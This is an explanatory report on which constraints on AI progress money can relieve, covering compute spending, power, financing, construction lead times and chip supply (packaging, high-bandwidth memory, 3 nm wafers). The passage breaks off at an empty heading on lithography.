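# Which Bottlenecks to AI Progress Money Can Buy Away and Which It Cannot

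## How money becomes AI progress

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numerical settings called parameters. Computers adjust these parameters by processing huge numbers of examples. A small group of frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, trains the most capable systems. Their progress depends on computing power, data, researchers and better methods. Computing power in turn requires chips, buildings to house them, electricity, and permission to build and connect. Money can buy some of these within months and others only after years, and a few barely respond to it. An input is a constraint, or bottleneck, when a shortage of it limits progress now and more of the other inputs would add little, as when a company has no electricity to run extra chips.

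### What goes into a model

"Compute" means both computing power and the arithmetic it performs, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the share that goes into a model the developer releases. The model first goes through pretraining, where it adjusts its parameters to predict what comes next in vast amounts of text. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that scored well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

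Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to the *Trends in AI* dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Training costs have risen more slowly, about 3.5-fold a year, mostly because a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023.

Experimental compute goes into research trials that never become a released model. Researchers test a change at small scale and pay for the large run only if it helps. Ted Moskovitz leads a team at Anthropic that does this work. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* (2026) describes it as reducing uncertainty before the company spends the compute.

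Inference compute runs a finished model for its users. It brings in revenue and also raises ability directly, because a model gives better answers when it spends more computation on intermediate steps. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. All three uses draw on the same stock of chips, so a developer that sells more access to its models has fewer chips left for research unless it gets more.

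Developers also need less computation each year to train a model to a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. At that rate, a training run next year would match one six times larger today. Better methods do not fully replace hardware, though, because some of them depend on large scale. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, gave a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale, while some other methods gave almost no gain, or did harm, at small scale. As a counterexample, the same analysis cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had limited access to the best chips because of export controls and trained its DeepSeek-V3 model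 in 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 1,900 chips running for two months.

Data sets a limit of its own, because a larger model needs more examples. Under the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, the amount of text should grow in proportion to the model, at roughly 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. Each token costs about six operations per parameter. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of text:

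C = 6 × N × D, and D = 20 × N, so C = 120 × N²

Compute therefore rises with the square of the data, so thirty times more text goes with thirty times more parameters and 900 times more compute.

Researchers link the other inputs by thinking of new methods, choosing which experiments get scarce chips, and judging the results. Labs now buy part of that work as compute, through AI coding agents. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the use of these agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026.

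### H100-equivalents and gigawatts

Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents rather than by counting chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines an H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision.

The industry measures data centers by the electricity they can draw. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, enough to power a mid-sized city such as San Diego. Some figures count only the computing equipment, and Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50%.

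An H100 needs 1,700 watts at peak, including its share of networking, cooling and other overhead, so a gigawatt can power about 590,000 H100s. Newer chips draw more power each but do far more work per watt. A gigawatt site holds about 400,000 chips of Nvidia's later GB200 generation, according to *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), and delivers more computation than 590,000 H100s would. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

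Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of computing equipment at a typical American site costs its owner about $8.5 billion a year. The annual cost rises to about $13 billion if the owner must replace the servers after three years, and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven.

### Spending in 2026

Most of the money passes through a few very large companies, which build data centers, use part of the capacity themselves and rent out the rest. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported at the end of October that five of them plan to invest as much as $828 billion in 2026: Amazon $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) up to $88 billion. These figures cover all capital spending, not only spending on AI, though AI data centers and chips are the largest cause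 of its growth.

Future commitments are larger still. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have promised more than $3 trillion for leases, buildings, energy and equipment, according to a Bloomberg count summarized in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have yet to start, some running for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its figure a year earlier. The companies report these sums in different ways, and some of the money has nothing to do with data centers, so the total gives only a rough sense of scale and is a poor measure of construction in any single year.

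Until recently these companies could pay for everything out of earnings. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. In the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at all five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's tally except Microsoft. Oracle had gone negative earlier and expects to recover in 2028.

Borrowing fills part of the gap, but lenders have become more careful. *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) reports that debt now pays for about a third of capital spending on AI, but new AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Investors demanded yields above 15% on the debt of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. They worry about returns. The research firm Gartner expects $7 trillion of infrastructure spending through 2030 against at most $3.6 trillion of related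 revenue. Anthropic is a counterexample, with revenue up nearly 50% in a single quarter. It spent close to $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter, and Epoch AI finds that this spending is growing fourfold a year. The timeline forecast later in this report covers how long such growth can last.

So far, the money has bought more hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The performance each dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, so spending on chips must have grown roughly 1.7-fold a year. Training compute has been growing twice as fast as this supply, which is possible only while frontier runs take a rising share of the world's chips. That share had room to rise because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI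 scaling*.

### Whether scaling could last until 2030

Training compute was growing about fourfold a year in August 2024, when Epoch AI published a study of whether power, chip production, data or communication delay would break the trend before 2030. Communication delay matters because a neural network's layers work in sequence, and the chips must exchange results at each step. Larger models need more steps, so beyond some size a training run cannot finish in a reasonable time, however many chips the developer adds.

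For each possible limit the group estimated the supply that one developer could obtain by 2030 and the largest training run it would allow:

| Possible limit | Supply for one developer by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ |
| Power across a network of US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
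| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Communication delay | – | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² |

The group concluded that a training run of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP was likely feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and would require about 6 GW of power. Of the four constraints the group considered, power would probably limit training runs first, followed by chips. Data was the most uncertain, with a range spanning almost four orders of magnitude, and communication delay was a distant concern.

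Two years on, electricity supply has influenced where companies build but hasn't halted construction. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Developers favour states like Texas, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes as having plentiful natural gas and fewer regulatory hurdles. Chip supply has grown in the upper half of the expected range. The 2024 forecast had the number of chips growing 30 to 100% a year and the speed of each new chip growing 44%, which together imply that total computing power would grow 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. The actual figure is about 2.5.

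The evidence on data is less direct, but it suggests that a lack of data is not blocking progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures OpenAI released on how well its models predict text after pretraining alone. The prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. That would be surprising if training data were generally scarce, although OpenAI measured the error on its own code, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of text.

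Communication delay has not come close to limiting AI training. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including reinforcement learning, according to company statements collected on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The lowest estimate of the delay limit is 30,000 times that amount.

The same disclosure also complicates the 2024 forecast. If the largest runs had followed the fourfold trend since mid-2024, they would have reached about 10²⁷ FLOP by now, ten times what most of those Claude models needed. A few of the Claude models may have needed much larger runs, and Anthropic is one company. Still, models have improved a great deal without single runs growing on schedule, and Bengio and colleagues attribute a rising share of the gains to techniques that developers apply after initial training. A ceiling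 on the largest possible run is therefore a weaker guide to progress than it seemed in 2024. Power and chips matter as much as before, because experiments and inference need them too, but a developer's total compute is the better figure to track.

### Short of money, or short of something else

In 2024, Epoch AI left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars that its largest run required. Five companies together now spend that much every year, though across all uses of AI. For them, availability often matters more than price, most clearly with electricity. At the power price, overhead and usage that Epoch AI assumes in its gigawatt model, electricity comes to about $0.6 billion of the $8.5 billion annual cost. Doubling the price of power would raise the total by about 7%. A company eager for capacity would pay that without much hesitation, but it would still have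 to wait for the grid connection.

CoreWeave was also short of compute in October, but for a different reason. Chips were available, but lenders wanted more than 15% to finance the company. A cheaper loan would have solved that problem, but it would do little for the company waiting for a grid connection. That company can outbid another customer for existing power, but the total supply grows only as fast as someone builds plants and lines.

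## How to test whether money can relieve a constraint

A company that cannot get a loan and one that cannot get a grid connection may both call compute their bottleneck. Six questions distinguish such cases. Their order matters because an early answer can make later questions unnecessary.

1. Does the input limit progress now, or is another one scarcer?
2. Does one firm's spending enlarge the total supply, or does it only outbid other buyers?
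3. How far does supply respond to a higher price after one, three and five years?
4. Which steps must follow one another, so that nobody can hurry them?
5. Is there a substitute?
6. Must someone give permission?

### Which input is scarce now

Suppose someone gave a company 10% more of an input for free. If the extra would sit idle, that input is not the constraint, however expensive it is.

Something close to this experiment happened in the chip rental market in late 2026. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced server chips fell 30 to 40% within a few weeks, according to the Chinese news agency Cailian Press in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). A new US export order had left a short-term surplus of chips on the American market, while higher financing costs and slow data center construction had reduced AI companies' demand. A company with no finished building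 for its chips gains little from cheaper ones, so its constraint is now the building or the loan that pays for it.

Prices fell for some other buyers. SpaceX cut the rent on small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Elon Musk confirmed the cut, but said that prices for the large clusters used to train big models were still rising. Any claim that chips are scarce should therefore specify the buyer and the cluster size.

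The test result also needs a date, because conditions can change within months. Around the start of June, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that the world's capacity to serve tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year while demand was growing about tenfold, as summarized in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). They thought a compute crunch was near or had already begun. Six months later, some sellers had servers they could not rent out.

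### One firm and the whole industry

In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the larger Colossus 2 nearby. The price was up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic got the chips without waiting for a new data center. The deal didn't add to the world's stock of chips, because xAI was already running them. The rent may still add to the supply later, since it gives xAI money to expand Colossus 2.

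Some purchases add to total supply and also take over existing supply. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces about $15.2 billion of loans for five data centers that the cloud company Fluidstack will lease for Anthropic's use, with room for 1.43 GW of computing equipment. Lenders provided the money before construction began, so the buildings add to the total. But the developers brought sites that already had large power connections, finished grid studies and permits, so the deal also took over existing places in the queue for power. Testing whether a purchase adds to total supply therefore requires looking at each component separately.

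### How far supply responds to price

Economists measure this response with the supply elasticity: the percentage rise in the quantity supplied for each one percent rise in price, over a stated period. For large changes they use logarithms. With Q for quantity and P for price, before (1) and after (2) the change:

elasticity = ln(Q₂ / Q₁) ÷ ln(P₂ / P₁)

In a hypothetical example, the price of a component doubles and stays there. After one year its makers ship 10% more, mostly by running extra shifts. After three years, with new production lines working, they ship 80% more.

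- One year: ln 1.10 ÷ ln 2 = 0.095 ÷ 0.693, or about 0.14
- Three years: ln 1.80 ÷ ln 2 = 0.588 ÷ 0.693, or about 0.85

If the one-year elasticity held at any price, buyers who wanted 50% more of the component next year would have to push its price up about 19-fold. Buyers who could wait three years would need a rise of about 60%. So one analyst can be right that supply is nearly fixed over one year, and another can be right that money will solve the problem over three. The five-year figure matters mainly for things that need a new chip factory or a large power plant.

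Even a high elasticity of supply may not be enough, so the test has to compare the supply response with the growth that buyers want. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold every year. Supply that grows 80% over three years would relieve very little for a company like that.

Market data rarely give a clean estimate of elasticity, or how much supply responds to price. A better chip design can lower the price of computing and raise the quantity sold in the same year, which makes the estimate negative without measuring how suppliers respond to price. Deliveries also lag orders, so the chips that arrive this quarter were ordered at earlier prices. And manufacturers decide whether to build a factory based on the price they expect when it opens, so a brief price spike may bring no new capacity. It is therefore usually more useful to find out how long new capacity takes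 to build and whether anyone has started building it.

### Steps that nobody can hurry

Lead time is the time between deciding to pay for something and having it in use. Money shortens it mostly by letting people work in parallel, as Anthropic and Fluidstack did when they used several developers at once. Money helps much less when one job has to wait for another. For the large sites it tracks, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between the completion of a building's roof and the start of operation, because workers still have to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network.

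In 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI built a forecast on lead times. They started from the behavior of investors, who do not know what a thousandfold larger computing stock would earn and will not pay for it in one go. Sam Altman's attempt to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024 met with disbelief from investors and chip manufacturers. Edelman and Ho expect investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide about the next one. Each round takes longer than the last, because bigger projects depend on things that take longer to build:

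| What the developer has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

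The evidence behind the table's rows varies in quality. For renting, Google Cloud takes reservations between six hours and three days ahead. For buying, Edelman and Ho cite a Meta expansion of 10,000 chips that took six months. For a factory upgrade, they add installation and ramp-up to the 12 to 18 months that chipmakers wait for new production machines. The evidence is weakest for very large data centers, where their examples range from about two years for a campus in Abilene, Texas, to four or five for Meta's Hyperion. They chose a figure near the low end because companies build such sites in phases and can overlap some of the work.

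The lead time rises from nothing at $30 million to between four and five years at $300 billion. That is four tenfold steps, so the study's rule is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. Edelman and Ho applied the rule to OpenAI, which by their estimate had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

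That five-year delay is longer than the rule seems to imply. A trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, or 1.8 tenfold steps, so adding a year per step just once would give a delay of less than two years. Edelman and Ho let the delays accumulate as the computing stock grows, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

They list several reservations themselves:

- The forecast is about a developer's whole computing stock. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if the developer gave them a larger share of it.
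- Investors might not have to wait for a product launch, if better benchmarks let them predict what a model will earn.
- Companies can sometimes build much faster than usual, as xAI did with the first Colossus, and can apply for permits before the money arrives. Edelman and Ho found little evidence on how much time extra spending buys.
- AI and robots could speed up design and construction, though they call this very speculative.
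- They may have missed some bottlenecks, such as training enough workers, which would make the slowdown worse.

They also allow that lead times might grow by only "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold increase. The 8-month figure seems inconsistent with the rule of about a year, which fits their table. If lead times grew by half as much, the delay would roughly halve, and the trillion-dollar cluster would come forward to 2032 or 2033.

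### The forecast against spending in 2026

The 2.2-fold growth rate comes from two estimates of OpenAI's compute spending, about $6 billion a year in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. Another year at that rate would have brought spending to about $29 billion, but the company's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May that it expected to spend $50 billion in 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says*, 2026). That is about triple its 2025 spending. Epoch AI also estimated in November that OpenAI's compute spending was tripling each year. At that pace, a $15 billion stock in 2025 would pass a trillion dollars in about 2029, assuming no delays.

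OpenAI also raised the compute target it gave investors, from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

The predicted slowdown had not reached the leading developers by the end of 2026, partly because they could take a larger share of the compute the industry was already building. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total, they will have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. From then on they can grow only as fast as the industry does. To keep growing fourfold a year, they would need the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion.

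Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has risen steadily since early 2023, by about 70% a year, and came to nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*. Epoch AI measured $156.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, close to the $155.1 billion the trend predicted. The computing capacity added each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since then, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

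Investors have also been less cautious than Edelman and Ho expected. Lenders led by the investment firm Apollo committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Epoch AI notes that much of the financing for Anthropic's expansion was arranged before its revenue jumped. The lenders pay in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, but the payments depend on equipment deliveries, not on what earlier chips have earned. Broadcom, which profits from each system sold, promised to cover most of the losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest part of the debt covered by that promise and 8.5% on the part without it.

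This may not last. By October, lenders were asking CoreWeave for more than 15% interest. According to Epoch AI, the five large companies' spending on buildings and equipment has been growing about 70% a year, while the cash their businesses bring in has been growing 23%. If they have to depend on cautious lenders, the pay-and-wait cycle could return. The 2035 date now looks too late for a single leading developer that can still outbid others. The argument behind that date fits the industry as a whole better, and will matter more once the leaders can take little more from everyone else.

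### Substitutes and permission

A shortage matters less when buyers can use a substitute. Anthropic runs on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, so a shortage of Nvidia chips alone would not stop it. But a substitute helps only if it avoids the scarce part. These chips all need high-bandwidth memory, so switching brands does not relieve a memory shortage. That memory now makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

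Substitutes are also often partial. The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another, and the later discussion of whether AI can replace researchers explains the formula.

The question of permission comes last because its answer can override all the others. An export order blocks a sale however much the foreign buyer offers. A company can pay for better lawyers and engineers and compensate the neighbors, but someone else still makes the decision, and the wait depends partly on politics. Edelman and Ho note that US federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, though they expected the current government to make these reviews less of an obstacle.

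### The four verdicts

The answers lead to one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | What paying more does |
|---|---|
| Buyable now | Brings more supply within about a year |
| Buyable after a wait | Brings more supply, but only after building work that takes years |
| Reallocated, not expanded | Moves existing supply from one buyer to another and leaves the total the same |
| Not for sale | Changes little, because the input depends mainly on permission, elapsed time or discovery |

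Each input is judged both for a single firm willing to outbid others and for the whole industry. Anthropic could buy compute at Colossus 1 immediately, but for the industry the deal only reallocated compute. For the invented component, money mostly reallocates supply between buyers in the first year, but by the third year, after a wait, it can buy additional supply.

Someone asking whether Anthropic will overtake OpenAI needs to know whether money can relieve a constraint for a single firm. A forecast of when AI systems in general will reach some level of ability depends mainly on whether money can relieve it for the whole industry.

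### Common mistakes

Prices can rise while supply is growing, so a high price doesn't prove that supply is fixed. Chip rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, a year in which Epoch AI expected the world's computing capacity to grow roughly threefold, because demand was growing even faster. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* was describing a "sudden overhang of supply". Part of that overhang came from the export order, which put more chips on the American market without anyone making more of them, so a falling price doesn't prove that production has increased.

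One firm's purchase may also not add to the total supply of compute. When Anthropic rents xAI's data center, the same chips appear in SpaceX's capital spending and again in Anthropic's compute bill, so adding up company announcements counts them twice. Some of this trade is now between AI developers. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* described AI companies that may have committed to more servers than they could use. Each of those deals moves compute from one company to another.

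Past lead times are not physical limits. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install chips after delivery, and by late 2025 it was installing them within weeks. Among the sites Epoch AI has tracked, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of power ranges from 1 to 3.6 years. This wide range suggests that much of a typical lead time comes from how companies organize and pay for the work. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show that construction has begun, so its figures leave out any time spent securing land and power beforehand.

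## Chips: processors, packaging and memory

An AI chip combines parts from several factories, and spending can increase the supply of some parts much sooner than others. Companies like Nvidia design the chips but order the processors, memory and assembly from a handful of suppliers. A shortage of any one of these limits how many chips can be made.

### Making an AI chip

The processor does the arithmetic. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes it by printing circuits in many layers onto a silicon disc called a wafer, then cutting the wafer into rectangular dies. Chipmakers label each generation of the process with a number of nanometers (nm), and a smaller number means denser circuits. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use 4 nm processes, while AMD's MI350 and Google's TPU v7 use 3 nm. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for these advanced processes.

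High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stores data and feeds it to the processor. It consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and PCs. Only three companies make HBM in quantity. South Korea's SK Hynix had 58% of the market by revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Samsung and the American company Micron had 21% each, according to Counterpoint Research figures in The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029*.

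Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the processor and the memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections for a modern AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

Epoch AI assumes that TSMC makes the processor dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before, with the memory already on hand. On that schedule, even a buyer with reserved capacity at every factory waits about four months.

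### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of each part went to the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) to find out which part was limiting production. When these designers use a tenth of the supply, they can get more by outbidding phone makers, but once they use nearly all of it, they can get more only if someone builds new capacity.

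| Part | Share used by the four designers | World supply |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | Nearly all in late 2024 and early 2025, then 80 to 85% | 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025 |
| HBM | About 62% in late 2024, nearly all in the second half of 2025 | $18 billion in 2024, $35 billion in 2025 |
| Advanced processor wafers | About 11% in 2024 and 2025 | 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers for chips produced in 2025 |

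Epoch AI estimated AI's share of each part from chip sales, the size of each die, the memory on each chip and the fraction of parts that fail. According to the notes to its *AI Chip Components explorer*, the quarterly figures are less certain than the annual ones. The figures leave out some designers, including Meta, Microsoft and Huawei, so AI's true share of each part is somewhat higher.

Packaging was the first part of the chip supply chain to run short. TSMC added packaging lines, and its capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, based on the midpoints of the estimates. No other step in the chain has expanded as quickly to meet demand.

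Memory became scarcer as the packaging shortage eased. Chinese companies stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in late 2024, until new US export controls stopped suppliers from selling to them. The four American designers bought the supply this freed and soon needed more, because newer chips carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. The four designers' spending on chip parts rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

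Processor wafers were a less severe constraint. TSMC's advanced lines were busy, but most of their output went into phones, PCs and networking equipment, and AI chip designers could pay more for capacity.

### Whether 3 nm wafers are now scarce

By 2026 that had become harder. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) put TSMC's 3 nm capacity in the second quarter at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month, still too little to meet demand. In June, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Packaging had tightened again too. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, described 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS packaging capacity as short late in the third quarter, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of it.

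The shortage continued into December. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, needs more wafers from TSMC, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026). Broadcom also named optical components and circuit boards as limits on its supply.

Other manufacturers cannot easily fill the gap. Rißka writes in *TSMC, Samsung und Intel* that Samsung failed to expand in time and Intel postponed its expansion. TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm wafers and shifting work among its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines, according to a statement by Wei quoted in Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*. Converting equipment adds 3 nm capacity sooner than building a new chip factory, or fab, would, but it leaves less capacity for customers who still want 5 nm chips.

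3 nm wafers now limit the number of AI chips, but AI chip designers can still get a larger share of the wafers. Google and Broadcom did so in the third quarter. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose about 65% in three months, to roughly 800,000 chips, according to a November estimate on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. Amazon's chip unit also got more 3 nm capacity, according to Chen's September report.

The four designers used about 400,000 advanced wafers for the chips they produced in 2025 (12% of 3.2 to 3.5 million). TSMC's 3 nm lines could make about 2 million wafers a year by mid-2026. If the designers' wafer use doubled twice and all their chips moved to 3 nm, they would need 1.6 million wafers a year, or 80% of that capacity. TSMC will have expanded by then, and some AI chips will stay on older processes. Even so, by this rough calculation, the designers can take wafers from other customers for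 perhaps two or three more years before they depend on new fabs, as they already do for memory.

Wafer prices give little warning of a shortage. Prices for 3 nm wafers were expected to rise only about 15% in the second half of 2026, although customers wanted more than TSMC could make. Wei said TSMC does not "play favorites" among its customers. If TSMC holds prices down and rations its wafers, a designer willing to pay double may still have to wait.

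### The memory shortage

Memory prices rose much more. HBM needs far more wafers per bit than standard DRAM and earns higher margins, so memory makers have shifted wafers to HBM, leaving fewer for other memory. The research firm TrendForce, cited in Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix to double memory wafer capacity within five years, chairman says* (2026), estimated that DRAM contract prices rose about 95% in the first quarter of 2026 and projected another 63% in the second. Together, the two increases would more than triple the price in six months.

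That made the memory makers extremely profitable. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won ($78.1 billion) in the third quarter, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). The company plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in all of 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025 but still less than half of that one quarter's profit.

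SK Hynix is not short of money, and its customers have reportedly offered to fund new production lines and pay for the machines that print the circuits. But Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, says a fab on a new site takes more than five years. In June, he said SK Hynix would double its wafer capacity within five years, three months after saying it had no plans for a new fab.

Doubling in five years works out to about 15% a year. If the tripled price lasted, the elasticity formula would give:

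ln 2 ÷ ln 3.18 = 0.693 ÷ 1.157, or about 0.6 over five years

The hypothetical component in the previous section reached 0.85 in three years. The true response of memory supply is probably weaker than 0.6, since SK Hynix would have added some of that capacity without the price rise. The 0.6 figure also reflects only one company's plan, and contract prices may not stay so high.

Some new capacity will arrive sooner because construction is already under way. SK Hynix expects its Indiana plant to begin volume production of HBM in the third quarter of 2029, nearly five years after the US government finalized grants and loans for the project in December 2024. The company's board has also approved 54.3 trillion won of investment through 2031, most of it for the second phase of its fabs in South Korea.

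SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through the end of 2030. *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung also expects several more years of shortage, and attributes the length of the shortage to increasingly complex manufacturing as well as to demand.

It is less clear how much of the coming output buyers have already reserved. In May, Epoch AI described all three HBM makers as effectively sold out. SK Hynix said in its October earnings presentation that long-term agreements cover more than 50% of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. That figure includes all kinds of memory, and it leaves a substantial part of those two years' output open to other buyers.

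Some of the cost falls on people who never use AI. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) describes shortages across several industries. Ganglani reports that the memory shortage has cut into the margins of phone, PC and game console makers, which are struggling to avoid raising prices. In the short run, some of the extra memory for AI is memory that would otherwise have gone into these devices.

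### Why memory makers fear a glut

The opposite forecast is an oversupply of memory within two years. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reported in July that investors had begun to ask whether heavy data center spending would lead to an oversupply of DRAM. SK Hynix's new fabs at Yongin, South Korea, could add to output from 2028. By late October, the company's shares had fallen just over half from their mid-year peak, as investors worried about slow data center construction and returns on AI spending.

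The long lead time explains much of the caution. If a fab takes more than five years to build, one started in mid-2026 would open after mid-2031, when SK Hynix expects the shortage to be over. Its owner would have spent tens of trillions of won in response to a price that may no longer hold. Long-term agreements for 2027 and 2028 do not reduce this risk, because they end well before the fab opens.

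This also explains why customers offer to fund production lines for a supplier that has plenty of cash. Their money would move the risk of an empty fab from the memory maker to the customer, so SK Hynix might build lines it otherwise would not. The money would not shorten construction.

Neither forecast comes from a neutral source. SK Hynix benefits when customers believe memory will stay scarce, because they are more likely to sign long contracts. Investors who sold its shares were betting partly on AI spending, which could fall much faster than anyone can build a fab. The Bank of Korea estimated that South Korea's exports could be as much as $100 billion below earlier forecasts if the big American technology companies cut back. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, expects demand to grow more moderately in any slowdown, without a sharp fall.

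Both sides know roughly how much capacity will open before 2029 because companies have already started building it. They disagree mainly about demand. If lower AI spending caused a glut, memory would be cheaper, but AI developers would have less money to buy it.

### Lithography

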